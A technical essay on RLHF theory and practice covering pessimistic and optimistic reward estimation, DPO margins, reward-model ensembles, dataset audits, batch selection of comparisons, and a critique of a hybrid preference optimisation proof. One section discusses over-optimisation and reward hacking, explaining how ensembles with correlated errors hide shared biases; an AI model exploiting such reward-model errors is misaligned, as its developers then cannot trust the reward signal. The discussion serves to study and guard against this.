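| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.71 | −0.66 |
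| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.71 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

After the penalty, response 4 comes first, even though no annotator saw it. It differs from response 3 in the same direction as response 1 differs from response 2, and the dataset has 1,000 comparisons in that direction. With a penalty multiplier below about 2, response 1 still comes first, and above about 3.2, response 3 does.

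A KL penalty alone reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the reference policy is uniform and η = 1, the Gibbs policy for the fitted rewards falls 0.60 short of optimal, while the untrained reference policy falls only 0.12 short.

### Two pessimistic procedures

Xiong and colleagues prove guarantees for two ways of applying such a penalty. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, φ(π) the average features of policy π's responses, ν a baseline feature vector, and ‖v‖ the uncertainty that the existing dataset leaves in direction v. The multiplier β is the earlier bound on the length of the error in θ.

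The first procedure penalises a policy's average uncertainty. It chooses the policy π̂ that maximises

θ̂·φ(π) − β‖φ(π) − ν‖ − η·KL(π‖π0).

The second penalises each response's uncertainty. It replaces the fitted reward with

r̂(x, a) = θ̂·φ(x, a) − β‖φ(x, a) − ν‖

and returns the Gibbs policy for r̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the results compare with any candidate policy π, including the best one, as follows:

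- first procedure: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β‖φ(π) − ν‖
- second procedure: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β·(the average of ‖φ(x, a) − ν‖ over π's responses) − η·KL(π‖π̂).

The proof of the first bound is short. Let F(π) be the first procedure's objective minus the constant θ̂·ν, and let J′(π) be J(π) minus the constant θ·ν. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the estimated and true values of θ·(φ(π) − ν) differ by at most β‖φ(π) − ν‖. Therefore

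F(π) ≤ J′(π) ≤ F(π) + 2β‖φ(π) − ν‖.

Since π̂ maximises F,

J′(π) ≤ F(π) + 2β‖φ(π) − ν‖ ≤ F(π̂) + 2β‖φ(π) − ν‖ ≤ J′(π̂) + 2β‖φ(π) − ν‖.

The constant θ·ν cancels, which leaves the bound.

If the developer sets ν to the average features of the reference policy and compares π̂ with that policy, the right-hand side of this bound is zero. On average over prompts, π̂ is then at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the dataset's coverage is, though it can still be worse on some prompts. If the dataset contains almost no information, the procedure may return the reference policy itself. The guarantee requires linear rewards, Bradley-Terry labels, a large enough β and exact maximisation.

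The second procedure lacks this property. A reference policy's individual responses differ from their average, so its penalty under the second procedure stays positive even when its penalty under the first is zero. By Jensen's inequality, the second procedure's uncertainty term is never smaller than the first's. Its practical advantage is that a developer can put r̂ straight into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

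A poor baseline can make either penalty needlessly large. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives no information about the first feature. With ν = 0, the uncertainty about either response grows without limit as λ shrinks, but with ν = (1, 0) the first feature cancels and the uncertainty stays bounded. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

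### What the dataset has to cover

The first bound depends on uncertainty in only one direction, the average feature difference between the best policy and the baseline. Single-policy coverage means the dataset is informative in this direction. This is a much weaker requirement than uniform coverage, which requires the dataset to be informative in every direction.

If the dataset is at least as informative about this direction as c·n0 comparisons that all have exactly this feature difference, the uncertainty is at most 1/√(c·n0). (Xiong and colleagues include an extra factor of √d, which is unnecessary under their assumption.) With ten features, B = 1, c = 0.1 and β = √d/γ, the shortfall is at most 0.32 for 100,000 comparisons and 0.08 for 1.5 million, ignoring constants.

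Other papers define coverage by probabilities. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy that produced the data. This definition doesn't need linear features, but it also doesn't account for how they can let data on some responses inform estimates for others. Under this definition, the four-response dataset doesn't cover response 4, because that response never appears in it.

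Pessimism isn't always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports that, with a KL penalty and single-policy coverage, using the fitted reward without pessimism achieves the same 1/ε rate as pessimistic methods. But under a strong penalty, the best policy still gives every response some probability, so covering it well means covering all the responses that the reference policy commonly writes. The four-response dataset doesn't cover them all. Pessimism is therefore most useful when the data come from other models or the penalty is weak.

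### The penalty in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes η·log(π/π0) as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the reward gap between the preferred response w and the rejected response l is

h = η·log(π(w)/π0(w)) − η·log(π(l)/π0(l)).

DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over the dataset, which is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

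To add pessimism, let Γ(a) be the penalty on response a, including the factor β. The second procedure's policy is proportional to π0·exp((r − Γ)/η), so the reward implied by the policy is now Γ higher than before. Xiong and colleagues show that the loss for each pair becomes

−log σ(h + Γ(w) − Γ(l)).

The difference Γ(w) − Γ(l) is a margin. If the preferred response is more uncertain, the margin is positive and the policy needs to change less to fit the label. For example, suppose the fitted reward gap is 0.8, Γ(w) = 0.5 and Γ(l) = 0.1. The policy then needs h = 0.4 instead of 0.8, so at η = 0.1 it raises the odds of w against l by a factor of about 55 rather than 3,000.

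The margin applies only to pairs in the dataset. If a response appears in none of them, its probability depends on how the network generalises, which the margin controls only indirectly.

### Ensembles as a stand-in for uncertainty

The covariance formula has no exact counterpart for a neural network whose features change during training. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose disagreement is used as the uncertainty estimate. Xiong and colleagues describe using five models and subtracting a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from the average score. They cite evidence that this reduces over-optimisation, in which the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

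Preference labels depend only on differences between rewards, so models that agree on every difference can still appear to disagree because their rewards are offset by a constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, adds a training term that centres each model's rewards near zero. It tests two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a linear reward head that uses the covariance formula. The linear head scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets.

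The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the features fixed did much better when started from an existing reward model than when started from a general language model. The comparison didn't include training any policies, so it doesn't show whether better uncertainty scores lead to better policies.

Ensembles also have a limit that no training recipe removes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse k models whose errors have equal variance s² and average correlation ρ. Then

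variance of the average score's error = s²·(1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k),

expected disagreement = s²·(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k.

With five models and s = 1, independent errors give an error variance of 0.20 and a disagreement of 0.80. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, the error variance rises to 0.84 but the disagreement falls to 0.16, which makes the ensemble look more reliable even though its error variance has increased.

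Comparing the models' scores can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate models would give if people liked long answers more. Only outside evidence, such as new human labels, can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab also cite earlier work in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

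Models trained on the same sparse data can share errors. In the four-response example, five models trained on the same unlucky label would all learn the wrong sign. Training each model on a random resample of the dataset helps, because a resample leaves out any given comparison 37% of the time. With five models, the chance that at least one is trained without the unlucky label is then 90%.

Two newer proposals avoid ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one model to predict an interval for each response's reward and gives uncertain responses less weight during policy training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for predicting a whole distribution of rewards and deriving a single adjusted reward from it.

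### Auditing the dataset

Before training, the developer should check what the n0 comparisons contain. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research textbook, includes such an audit as an exercise, covering provenance, licence, the source of the labels, duplicates and malformed pairs. A fuller audit could go as follows.

1. **Identify the models that wrote the responses.** If one model wrote most of the preferred responses and another most of the rejected ones, a reward model may learn to recognise the writer instead of the quality.
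2. **Find out who labelled them.** High agreement between AI labellers isn't proof of accuracy, because they can share errors. In a check of 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the agreement among people.
3. **Count repeated information once.** With λ = 1, one label leaves an uncertainty of 0.71 in its direction. A hundred copies of it would appear to reduce this to 0.10. Rankings need similar care. A ranking of four responses produces six pairs, but the error bound of Zhu and colleagues shrinks with the number of rankings, not pairs.
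4. **Test the labels.** Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels.
5. **Look for thin areas.** In the four datasets that weren't purely about code, Djuhera and colleagues found that 37–51% of prompts sought information, while editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6%. Counts by prompt type can still hide a thin direction, so the developer should also calculate the covariance matrix, using features from the last layer of a reward model.
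6. **Compare the data with the current model's responses.** The developer samples two responses to each of a set of recent prompts and calculates the uncertainty of their feature difference. If it is usually much higher than for pairs in the dataset, the reward model will be extrapolating.

A label that disagrees with the reward model in the fourth step isn't necessarily wrong, since even the true rewards would fail to predict many labels. Filtering can still help. Djuhera and colleagues combined several quality measures to build a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and it performed better on key benchmarks. But removing only the labels that disagree with a reward model's predictions exaggerates reward gaps. If a developer drops half of the minority labels on a pair with a true gap of 0.8, the fitted gap rises to about 1.5.

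### Stopping or buying new comparisons

The proof of the first bound also suggests a stopping rule. The pessimistic value F(π̂) is a lower limit on the first policy's value, and the largest F(π) + 2β‖φ(π) − ν‖ over all candidates is an upper limit on the best policy's. The developer can stop if the gap between these limits is smaller than any improvement worth paying for. With thousands of features, however, β is so large that this condition would almost never be met.

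A direct test is more practical. The developer can compare the first policy with the reference policy on recent prompts, using the 625-comparison test described earlier. At the illustrative prices, this test costs about $2,200, while a full round costs $40,000 before the cost of labels. The test also provides the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks.

If the policy wins clearly and its responses resemble those in the dataset, it is reasonable to stop. If it loses on prompts that the dataset seems to cover well, the problem is probably in the labels or features, and the developer should investigate them before buying more data. If it loses mainly on types of prompts that matter to users but have few examples in the dataset, new comparisons on those prompts are probably worth buying.

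A developer who can't buy labels can generate new responses and let the fitted reward model label them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this can help because a reward model may generalise better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. They also reduce the number of draws needed to sample from the Gibbs policy by rejection, which means drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping only some. If the best response has a reward 1 higher than a typical one and η = 0.1, the developer would keep about one response in 22,000. Going through ten intermediate policies raises the share kept to about 40% at each of the 11 steps. But the reward model's labels contain no new information about people's preferences, so they can't correct its errors where the original dataset has few comparisons.

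## Choosing which responses to compare in each round

A developer who buys new comparisons must choose which responses to show annotators. Suppose two types of response seem better than the reference policy's usual answer. The uncertainties in the table include the multiplier β, so each true gain very probably lies between the low and high ends of its range.

| Type | Estimated gain in reward | Uncertainty | Low end | High end |
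|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

A pessimist compares the low ends of the two ranges and deploys A (0.28 against 0.15), while an optimist compares the high ends and tests B (0.55 against 0.32). A schedule can need both rules because deploying and testing have different consequences. If the developer deploys B and its gain is only 0.15, users get worse answers, but if annotators compare B with other responses and find it poor, the developer loses only the price of the labels. More labels on A would not change the choice to deploy it, since its low end is already above B's.

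Suppose B's true gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.55. Deploying A gives an average gain of 0.30, and deploying B untested gives 0.35. A developer who first measures B accurately and then deploys the better type gets 0.38 on average, and never does much worse than A. But if B's estimate stays at 0.35, a small test isn't enough to make a pessimist switch to B, because the estimate's uncertainty must first fall below 0.07. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so this takes about eight times as many comparisons of B as the dataset already holds.

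### A main policy and an exploring policy

In the batched method of Xiong and colleagues, each comparison pairs a response from the main policy, π1, with one from the exploring policy, π2. The main policy is the best guess, with no adjustment for uncertainty. The exploring policy is allowed to give poor responses because only the main policies are candidates for deployment.

- If the existing dataset covers the best policy well, π2 is the reference policy in every round.
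- If it doesn't, π2 is the policy with the greatest uncertainty relative to the main policy, ‖φ(π) − φ(π1)‖, among all policies π that satisfy η·KL(π‖π1) ≤ β‖φ(π) − φ(π1)‖.

The limit on KL is a form of optimism. Because the main policy, π1, is the Gibbs policy for the fitted rewards, η·KL(π‖π1) is exactly how far π falls short of π1 if those rewards are correct. The limit therefore allows a policy only if the high end of its estimated value reaches the main policy's estimated value. With η = 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.20 (including β), the KL divergence can be as large as 2. A policy that produces only one type of response can meet this limit if the main policy produces that type at least 14% of the time.

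The best policy π\* always satisfies the limit if β is large enough. For true weights θ and fitted weights θ̂,

J(π\*) − J(π1) = (θ − θ̂)·(φ(π\*) − φ(π1)) − η·KL(π\*‖π1).

The left-hand side is nonnegative because π\* is optimal. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the first term on the right is at most β‖φ(π\*) − φ(π1)‖, so η·KL(π\*‖π1) is also at most that.

### What the guarantee for existing data leaves open

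The proof that some round has little left to learn, described earlier, uses the most uncertain policy as π2. Xiong and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers the simpler choice, in which π2 is the reference policy. After about d log d rounds of m comparisons, the main policy in at least one round has a shortfall of at most about

√(d/(γ²m)) + β‖φ(π\*) − φ(π0)‖,

leaving out logarithms, constants and a KL term that only lowers the bound. The uncertainty here depends on both the existing dataset and the new comparisons collected so far. If the existing dataset is about as large as the online budget N and keeps this uncertainty below C/√N, a shortfall of ε takes about (d² + d·C²)/(γ²ε²) new comparisons. (When the paper restates the bound for a dataset with good coverage, it prints d² instead of d in the first term, but the proof gives d.)

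The theorem doesn't prove that the new comparisons are worth collecting. The proof reaches its final bound by replacing the uncertainty after all the data with the uncertainty after the existing data alone. The pessimistic policy from the previous section already has a bound of 2β times that uncertainty without any new labels. With ten features, B = 1, c = 0.1 and 100,000 existing comparisons, that policy's bound was 0.32. Adding 100,000 comparisons in 36 rounds gives a bound of 0.47 (0.31 from the first term and 0.16 from the second), so the guarantee is worse with twice the data.

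Xiong and colleagues argue qualitatively that the real result should be better. As the main policy approaches π\*, comparing its responses with the reference policy's gives information in the direction that the bound depends on. If the main policy were equal to π\*, each new comparison would on average count fully in this direction, whereas each existing one counts for a tenth. The uncertainty would then fall from 0.010 to 0.003, and the second term from 0.16 to about 0.05. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the main policy gets close to π\*, which the theorem is supposed to establish.

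### Practical substitutes for the exploring policy

Nobody can compute the most uncertain policy exactly for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues list three substitutes. Each makes the two responses differ without moving too far from the main policy.

Anthropic compared responses from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints differ where training has recently changed the model, but the reward model may not be uncertain there.

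**Different temperatures.** Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Rare responses then appear more often, whether or not they are informative.

The developer can compare a best-of-n response with an ordinary sample from the main policy. The best-of-n response is the one that the reward model scores highest among n draws from that policy. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8. At η = 0.1, the KL penalty is then at most about 0.12.

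Best-of-n selects for high estimates and ignores uncertainty. If B's estimate in the opening example were 0.25 instead of 0.35, the high end of its range would still be 0.45, well above A's. But ranking by the reward model's estimates would always put A above B, so B would appear only in the plain samples. A developer with an ensemble could instead rank the n responses by the high ends of their ranges.

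A developer can easily check any of these substitutes before paying annotators by generating a few thousand pairs with each method and calculating their average uncertainty from the existing covariance matrix. If a method's pairs are no more uncertain on average than pairs of plain samples, the method isn't exploring.

### Optimism inside the training loss

Another approach changes the training loss so that the main policy itself explores. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives the form that several of these methods share. Instead of choosing the reward function r that best fits the labels, the learner minimises

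loss on the labels − α·J\*(r),

where J\*(r) is the value that the best policy would have if r were correct. Among reward functions that fit almost equally well, this favours the one that promises most. If the promise is false, the policy's next responses produce labels that show it.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term, α·J\*(r), for both rules. Its method, VPO, subtracts the term when the developer can collect new labels and adds it when the dataset is fixed. The second version favours reward functions with a lower best achievable value, so it is pessimistic without calculating any uncertainties.

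One obstacle is that adding 5 to every reward would raise J\* by 5 without changing the fit. VPO therefore requires rewards to average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy. For a single prompt, the reward is r = η log(π/π0) + η log Z, and J\*(r) = η log Z. Averaging the first equation over the calibration policy's responses makes its left-hand side zero, so

J\*(r) = −η·(average of log(π/π0) over the calibration policy's responses).

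The developer can then add this term directly to the DPO loss. If the developer plans to collect more labels, training with the term lowers the probability of the calibration responses, which leaves more probability for other responses. But if the dataset is fixed, training raises the probability of the calibration responses, as if the model were also learning to imitate them.

The opening example shows the effect of the sign. Suppose the calibration policy always gives the usual answer, and the reference policy gives the usual answer, A and B with equal probability. Suppose also that η = 0.1, α = 5, and the loss on the labels is quadratic around the estimates, with the uncertainties as standard errors. The extra term then moves each estimate by the product of α, the estimate's squared uncertainty and the response's probability under the fitted policy.

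| Rule | Fitted gain of A | Fitted gain of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fit | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Pessimistic | 0.299 | 0.268 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

A hardly moves because its squared uncertainty is a hundredth of B's.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, adds nearly the same optimistic term to DPO and uses the reference policy as the calibration policy. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when η is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

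The two methods have very different guarantees. XPO needs about C·log|Π|/ε² comparisons, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, ignoring other logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the largest reward. C, the coverability, is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any candidate policy and its probability under the best possible sampling distribution. When there are only two responses, C is at most 2, because a sampler can give each one half the time. The earlier example, in which online DPO could fail even after a number of comparisons exponential in 1/η, is one such case.

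VPO's regret bound for N comparisons contains an exponential factor, exp(2B + B/η)·√(dN), when the calibration policy is the reference policy. With B = 1, η = 0.1 and d = 10 features, the bound guarantees an average regret below 1 only after about 260 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Both papers analyse one comparison per update and say that the analysis extends to batches. Cen and colleagues state, without a separate proof, that making M comparisons per update reduces the regret bound by a factor of √M. Taken literally, this means the average shortfall depends only on the total number of comparisons, not on the number of rounds. Neither paper works out how few rounds are enough.

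These terms may also explore in the wrong places. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that existing bonuses under a KL penalty can favour responses that the reference policy already produces often. One possible reason is that the extra term is proportional to the fitted policy's probability. If the example above included another type with the same estimate and uncertainty as B, but which the reference policy produced only once in 1,000 responses, the term would raise that type's reward by less than 0.001, compared with 0.18 for B. XPO's theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, and gradients this small could make that difficult for rare responses.

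Another objection is that the choice of the second response in each pair matters as much as the choice of the first, because labels depend only on differences in reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the sampling rules of existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently for this reason. Its own algorithm aims to reduce uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, but the analysis covers only a fixed set of options without prompts.

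### Small gains in experiments

Both methods have been tested on language models over three rounds, with a preference model supplying the labels. The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own. Each pair of columns comes from a different starting model.

| Round | XPO | DPO, same setup | VPO | DPO, similar setup |
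|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.14 | 23.27 | 22.53 | 20.53 |
| 2 | 24.65 | 23.68 | 21.84 | 22.12 |
| 3 | 29.35 | 27.33 | 22.15 | 22.19 |

XPO finished two points ahead, but Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with another random seed can change the score by three or four points. They also tested a model from earlier work, trained by comparing the best and worst of eight responses in each round. It scored higher than XPO on this benchmark (31.7) but lower on another (23.1 against 27.2), and its training used four times as many generated responses. VPO scored highest after the first of its three rounds. These results don't show that optimism in the loss is better than simple best-of-n sampling.

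The evidence for VPO's pessimistic version is somewhat stronger. On a fixed dataset of science questions, DPO's accuracy dropped considerably after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most active exploration methods add a bonus to a DPO-style loss. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* instead trains a reward model that represents its uncertainty and uses that uncertainty to choose informative pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline training on 200,000 labels. The method also updates the models continually and changes the reward signal, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain.

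### When poor responses have a cost

If paid annotators supply the labels, a developer can explore in every round and apply pessimism only to the final choice. If the labels come from users, each test of B may lower the reward by 0.15 or more compared with A. The right balance between exploration and pessimism then depends on how many later responses the test results can improve.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this problem for K options with noisy scores and some existing trials of each. With one trial left, an optimistic method may pick an option just because it is untried, even though no later trial can use the result. Over many trials, a pessimistic method may never try the best option. For ten options with 100 existing trials each, the worst-case regret over 100,000 new trials is about 10,000 for the pessimistic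 method and 1,000 for the optimistic one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their algorithm sets a benchmark slightly below the best low end in the existing data. The difference, a, is the allowance that each pessimistic trial adds to an exploration budget. Before each trial, the learner adds up:

- the low end minus the benchmark, for every optimistic trial so far and for the one under consideration
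- the allowance a, for every pessimistic trial so far and every trial still to come.

If the total is positive, the learner makes the optimistic choice. Otherwise, it makes the pessimistic one.

In the opening example, an allowance of 0.01 puts the benchmark at 0.27. Testing B uses 0.12 of the budget, because B's low end is 0.15. With 13 trials, the other 12 contribute exactly 0.12, so the budget isn't positive and the learner always chooses A. With 14 trials, it tests B once. With 1,300 trials, it can test B 99 times even if B's low end never rises. If the tests go well, the low end rises and each test uses less of the budget.

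After t trials, the total reward is at most t·(a + b) below what the policy behind the existing data would have earned, where a is the allowance and b measures the uncertainty about that policy's value. Limiting exploration adds at most about 12K·log(K/δ)/a to the optimistic method's regret bound. A larger allowance therefore gives less protection at the start but makes it possible to find the best option sooner. In experiments, allowances between b/10 and b worked best.

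A developer could apply the same accounting to a round, although the theorem doesn't cover comparisons or batches. In a round of 1,300 user conversations, the budget allows 99 tests of B before any results come in, so they can all run in parallel.

*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proposes probability matching, in which the learner picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. If B's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.55 and A's is close to 0.30, the learner tests B about 62.5% of the time. This also suits batches, because a batch of 1,000 would include about 625 tests of B and 375 of A, whereas a purely optimistic rule would test only B.

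### Spreading a batch

A sequential learner recalculates the uncertainty after every comparison, so it soon moves on from a direction it has tested. But the matrix that Xiong and colleagues use to choose the exploring policy includes only data from earlier rounds, so the pair that looks most informative at the start of a round still looks most informative after the developer has selected it 500 times in that round.

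Suppose candidate pairs lie in three perpendicular directions, each with a feature difference of length 1, and the current uncertainties are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A developer who ranks pairs by uncertainty uses all 1,000 comparisons in the batch on the first direction. This lowers its uncertainty to 0.03 but leaves the others at 0.9 and 0.8. Splitting the batch almost equally among the directions lowers all three uncertainties to 0.055.

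The developer can find such a split before anyone labels the pairs:

1. Generate a large pool of candidate pairs, using many prompts and several policies.
2. Select the pair with the greatest uncertainty and add its zzᵀ to the matrix.
3. Update the uncertainty of the remaining pairs. For a pair with feature difference v, the squared uncertainty falls by (vᵀΣ⁻¹z)²/(1 + zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ is the matrix before the addition.
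4. Repeat until the batch is full, then send all the pairs to annotators.

Once the developer selects a pair, near-copies of it lose most of their uncertainty and drop down the ranking. Choosing 10,000 pairs from a pool of 100,000 with 4,096 features takes roughly 4 trillion multiplications, which is little computation compared with training a language model.

Other methods vary the batch through their choice of sampling policies. Kim and colleagues draw half of each batch from a design that covers every feature direction, as described earlier. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) collects the responses for comparison without using the reward, and proves that this reduces the human feedback needed.

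However, covering every direction can waste labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that choosing comparisons by uncertainty often works better than choosing them at random, but warns against learning about behaviour that the current policy may never produce. A developer can reduce this waste by limiting the pool to responses whose upper value estimate is at least the main policy's estimated value, then spreading the batch among them.

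The survey also warns that informative comparisons can be hard for people to judge, though this depends on how the developer measures information. If two reward models both give the first response a 50% chance of winning, the label is as unpredictable as possible but can't show which model is right. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label provides about 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. Selecting pairs by this expected information gain favours those where each model is confident but the models disagree, which annotators usually find easier to judge.

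## How many new comparisons and rounds an existing dataset saves

The greedy procedure for spreading a batch can start from the covariance matrix of an existing dataset, so new labels go mainly to directions the old labels leave uncertain. For linear rewards, the developer can use the same matrix to estimate the saving before buying any labels.

### The saving in the linear model

Let Σ₀ be the covariance matrix before the first round and Σ_N the matrix after N new comparisons, each with a feature difference of length at most 1. The squared uncertainties of the new comparisons, each measured just before its label arrives, add up to at most about twice the increase in the log determinant, log det Σ_N − log det Σ₀. This increase therefore measures how much remains to be learned.

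To bound it, take the eigenvectors of Σ₀ as axes and let n_i be the eigenvalue on axis i. This is the number of old comparisons in that direction, with the regulariser λ = 1 counted as one more. Rescaling the axes turns Σ₀ into the identity matrix, and the i-th diagonal entry of the new matrix is then at most 1 + N/n_i. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant is no larger than the product of the diagonal entries, so

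log det Σ_N − log det Σ₀ ≤ the sum over directions of log(1 + N/n_i).

The table gives this sum for d = 10 and N = 10,000. The regret bound of an optimistic learner is proportional to the square root of the sum. The number of updates under the determinant-doubling rule is at most the sum divided by log 2.

| Old comparisons in each of eight directions | Old comparisons in each of the other two | Left to learn | Regret bound falls by a factor of | Limit on updates, about |
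|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.1 | – | 133 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 37.6 | 1.6 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 24.0 | 2.0 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 19.2 | 2.2 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 14 |

In the fourth row, the eight covered directions contribute only 0.8 to the total, and the two empty ones contribute 18.4. No amount of extra data in the covered directions would save much more, but 200 old comparisons in the empty ones would nearly halve what is left to learn.

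The limits on updates are slightly too high, because the sum counts all 10,000 new comparisons toward every direction. Dividing the comparisons among the directions lowers the limit without old data from 133 to the 99 given earlier, and the limit with old data from 28 to 24. If the developer waits for the determinant to increase 16-fold instead of doubling, the limits are 24 updates without old data and six with it.

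The saving in labels is larger than the saving in regret. With 100,000 old comparisons in each of eight directions, about 1,600 new comparisons give the same bound on average regret as 10,000 would without old data. At $3.50 a label, the 800,000 old comparisons save about $29,000. All these figures come from comparing upper bounds, and they hold only if the old and new labels reflect the same preferences.

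### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, claim a saving of this kind for language models. Their algorithm, HPO, adds old data to XPO, the optimistic version of DPO described earlier. It makes one new comparison per step:

1. Draw a prompt, generate one response from the current policy and one from a second sampling policy, and obtain a label.
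2. Draw g pairs at random from the old dataset, returning each pair before drawing the next. (The paper calls this number γ.)
3. Fit the next policy to all the new comparisons and the g old ones, using the DPO loss plus XPO's optimistic term.
4. After N steps, return whichever of the policies has the highest value J.

With g = 0, this is XPO. The last step requires the true value of every policy, so in practice the developer would need a validation set. The paper doesn't analyse a batched version, so it doesn't give a number of rounds.

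Theorem 1 bounds the shortfall of the returned policy. Leaving out logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward, the bound is

√((1 + g/N)·E·log|Π|/N),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and E measures how often a new comparison can still surprise the learner. Old data lower E. (The printed definition of E multiplies the old data's contribution by the number of steps so far, but the proofs count it only once, as the calculations below do.) For linear rewards, log|Π| is roughly d, and E is at most about twice the increase in the log-determinant.

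Theorems 2 and 3 show that after n comparisons, any purely offline or purely online algorithm has a shortfall of at least order d/√n on some problem. Theorem 4 shows that HPO's shortfall is of order √(d·d_h/N) when g is proportional to N. Here d_h is the number of directions that the old data hardly cover, those along which the average of zzᵀ over the old pairs has an eigenvalue of order 1/N or less. Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO's shortfall is below both lower bounds whenever d_h is clearly smaller than d.

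### Gaps in the proof

Theorem 4 can't be right as stated, because its bound doesn't depend on n0. Suppose the old dataset has ten comparisons, one in each of ten directions. The average of zzᵀ then has eigenvalues of 0.1, far above 1/N for N = 10,000, so d_h and the bound are both zero. An online learner that can sample every direction could collect those ten comparisons itself and then run HPO. It would have almost no shortfall after 10,010 comparisons, which contradicts Theorem 3.

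One source of the problem is step 2 of the algorithm. The proof assumes that each of the g draws has a fresh label, but with ten old labels and g = 10,000, each label appears about 1,000 times.

The last step of the proof has a separate error. Let λ_i be the eigenvalue of the average of zzᵀ in direction i. The proof bounds E by twice the sum of

log(1 + 4N/(gλ_i)),

leaving out a small regulariser, and then keeps only the d_h poorly covered directions. The other directions still contribute, however. Since z has length at most 2, the eigenvalues add up to at most 4. Because log(1 + 4/λ) is a convex function of λ, the sum for g = N is smallest when every eigenvalue equals 4/d. Its value is then

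d·log(1 + d),

or 24 for ten features, even though d_h is zero. Substituting this into Theorem 1 gives a shortfall of order √(d²·log(1 + d)/N), which is slightly above the lower bound that HPO was supposed to beat.

Choosing a different g doesn't help. Theorem 1 multiplies E by 1 + g/N, and with x = g/N the product is at least of order

d·(1 + x)·log(1 + d/x),

which is never less than d. For d = 10, its smallest value is about 46, at x ≈ 0.4. The paper's argument therefore can't give a bound of lower order than d/√N, however good the old data are. With g = N, old data can at best replace a factor of log N with log d.

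For 800,000 old comparisons in ten dimensions, the offline lower bound, d/√n0, is 0.011. Even if Theorem 4 were correct, its bound for HPO with N = 10,000 and d_h = 2 would be 0.045, which is higher than the offline bound it is meant to improve on. An offline learner could still do much worse than 0.011 on a dataset with two empty directions, because the lower bound isn't specific to that dataset.

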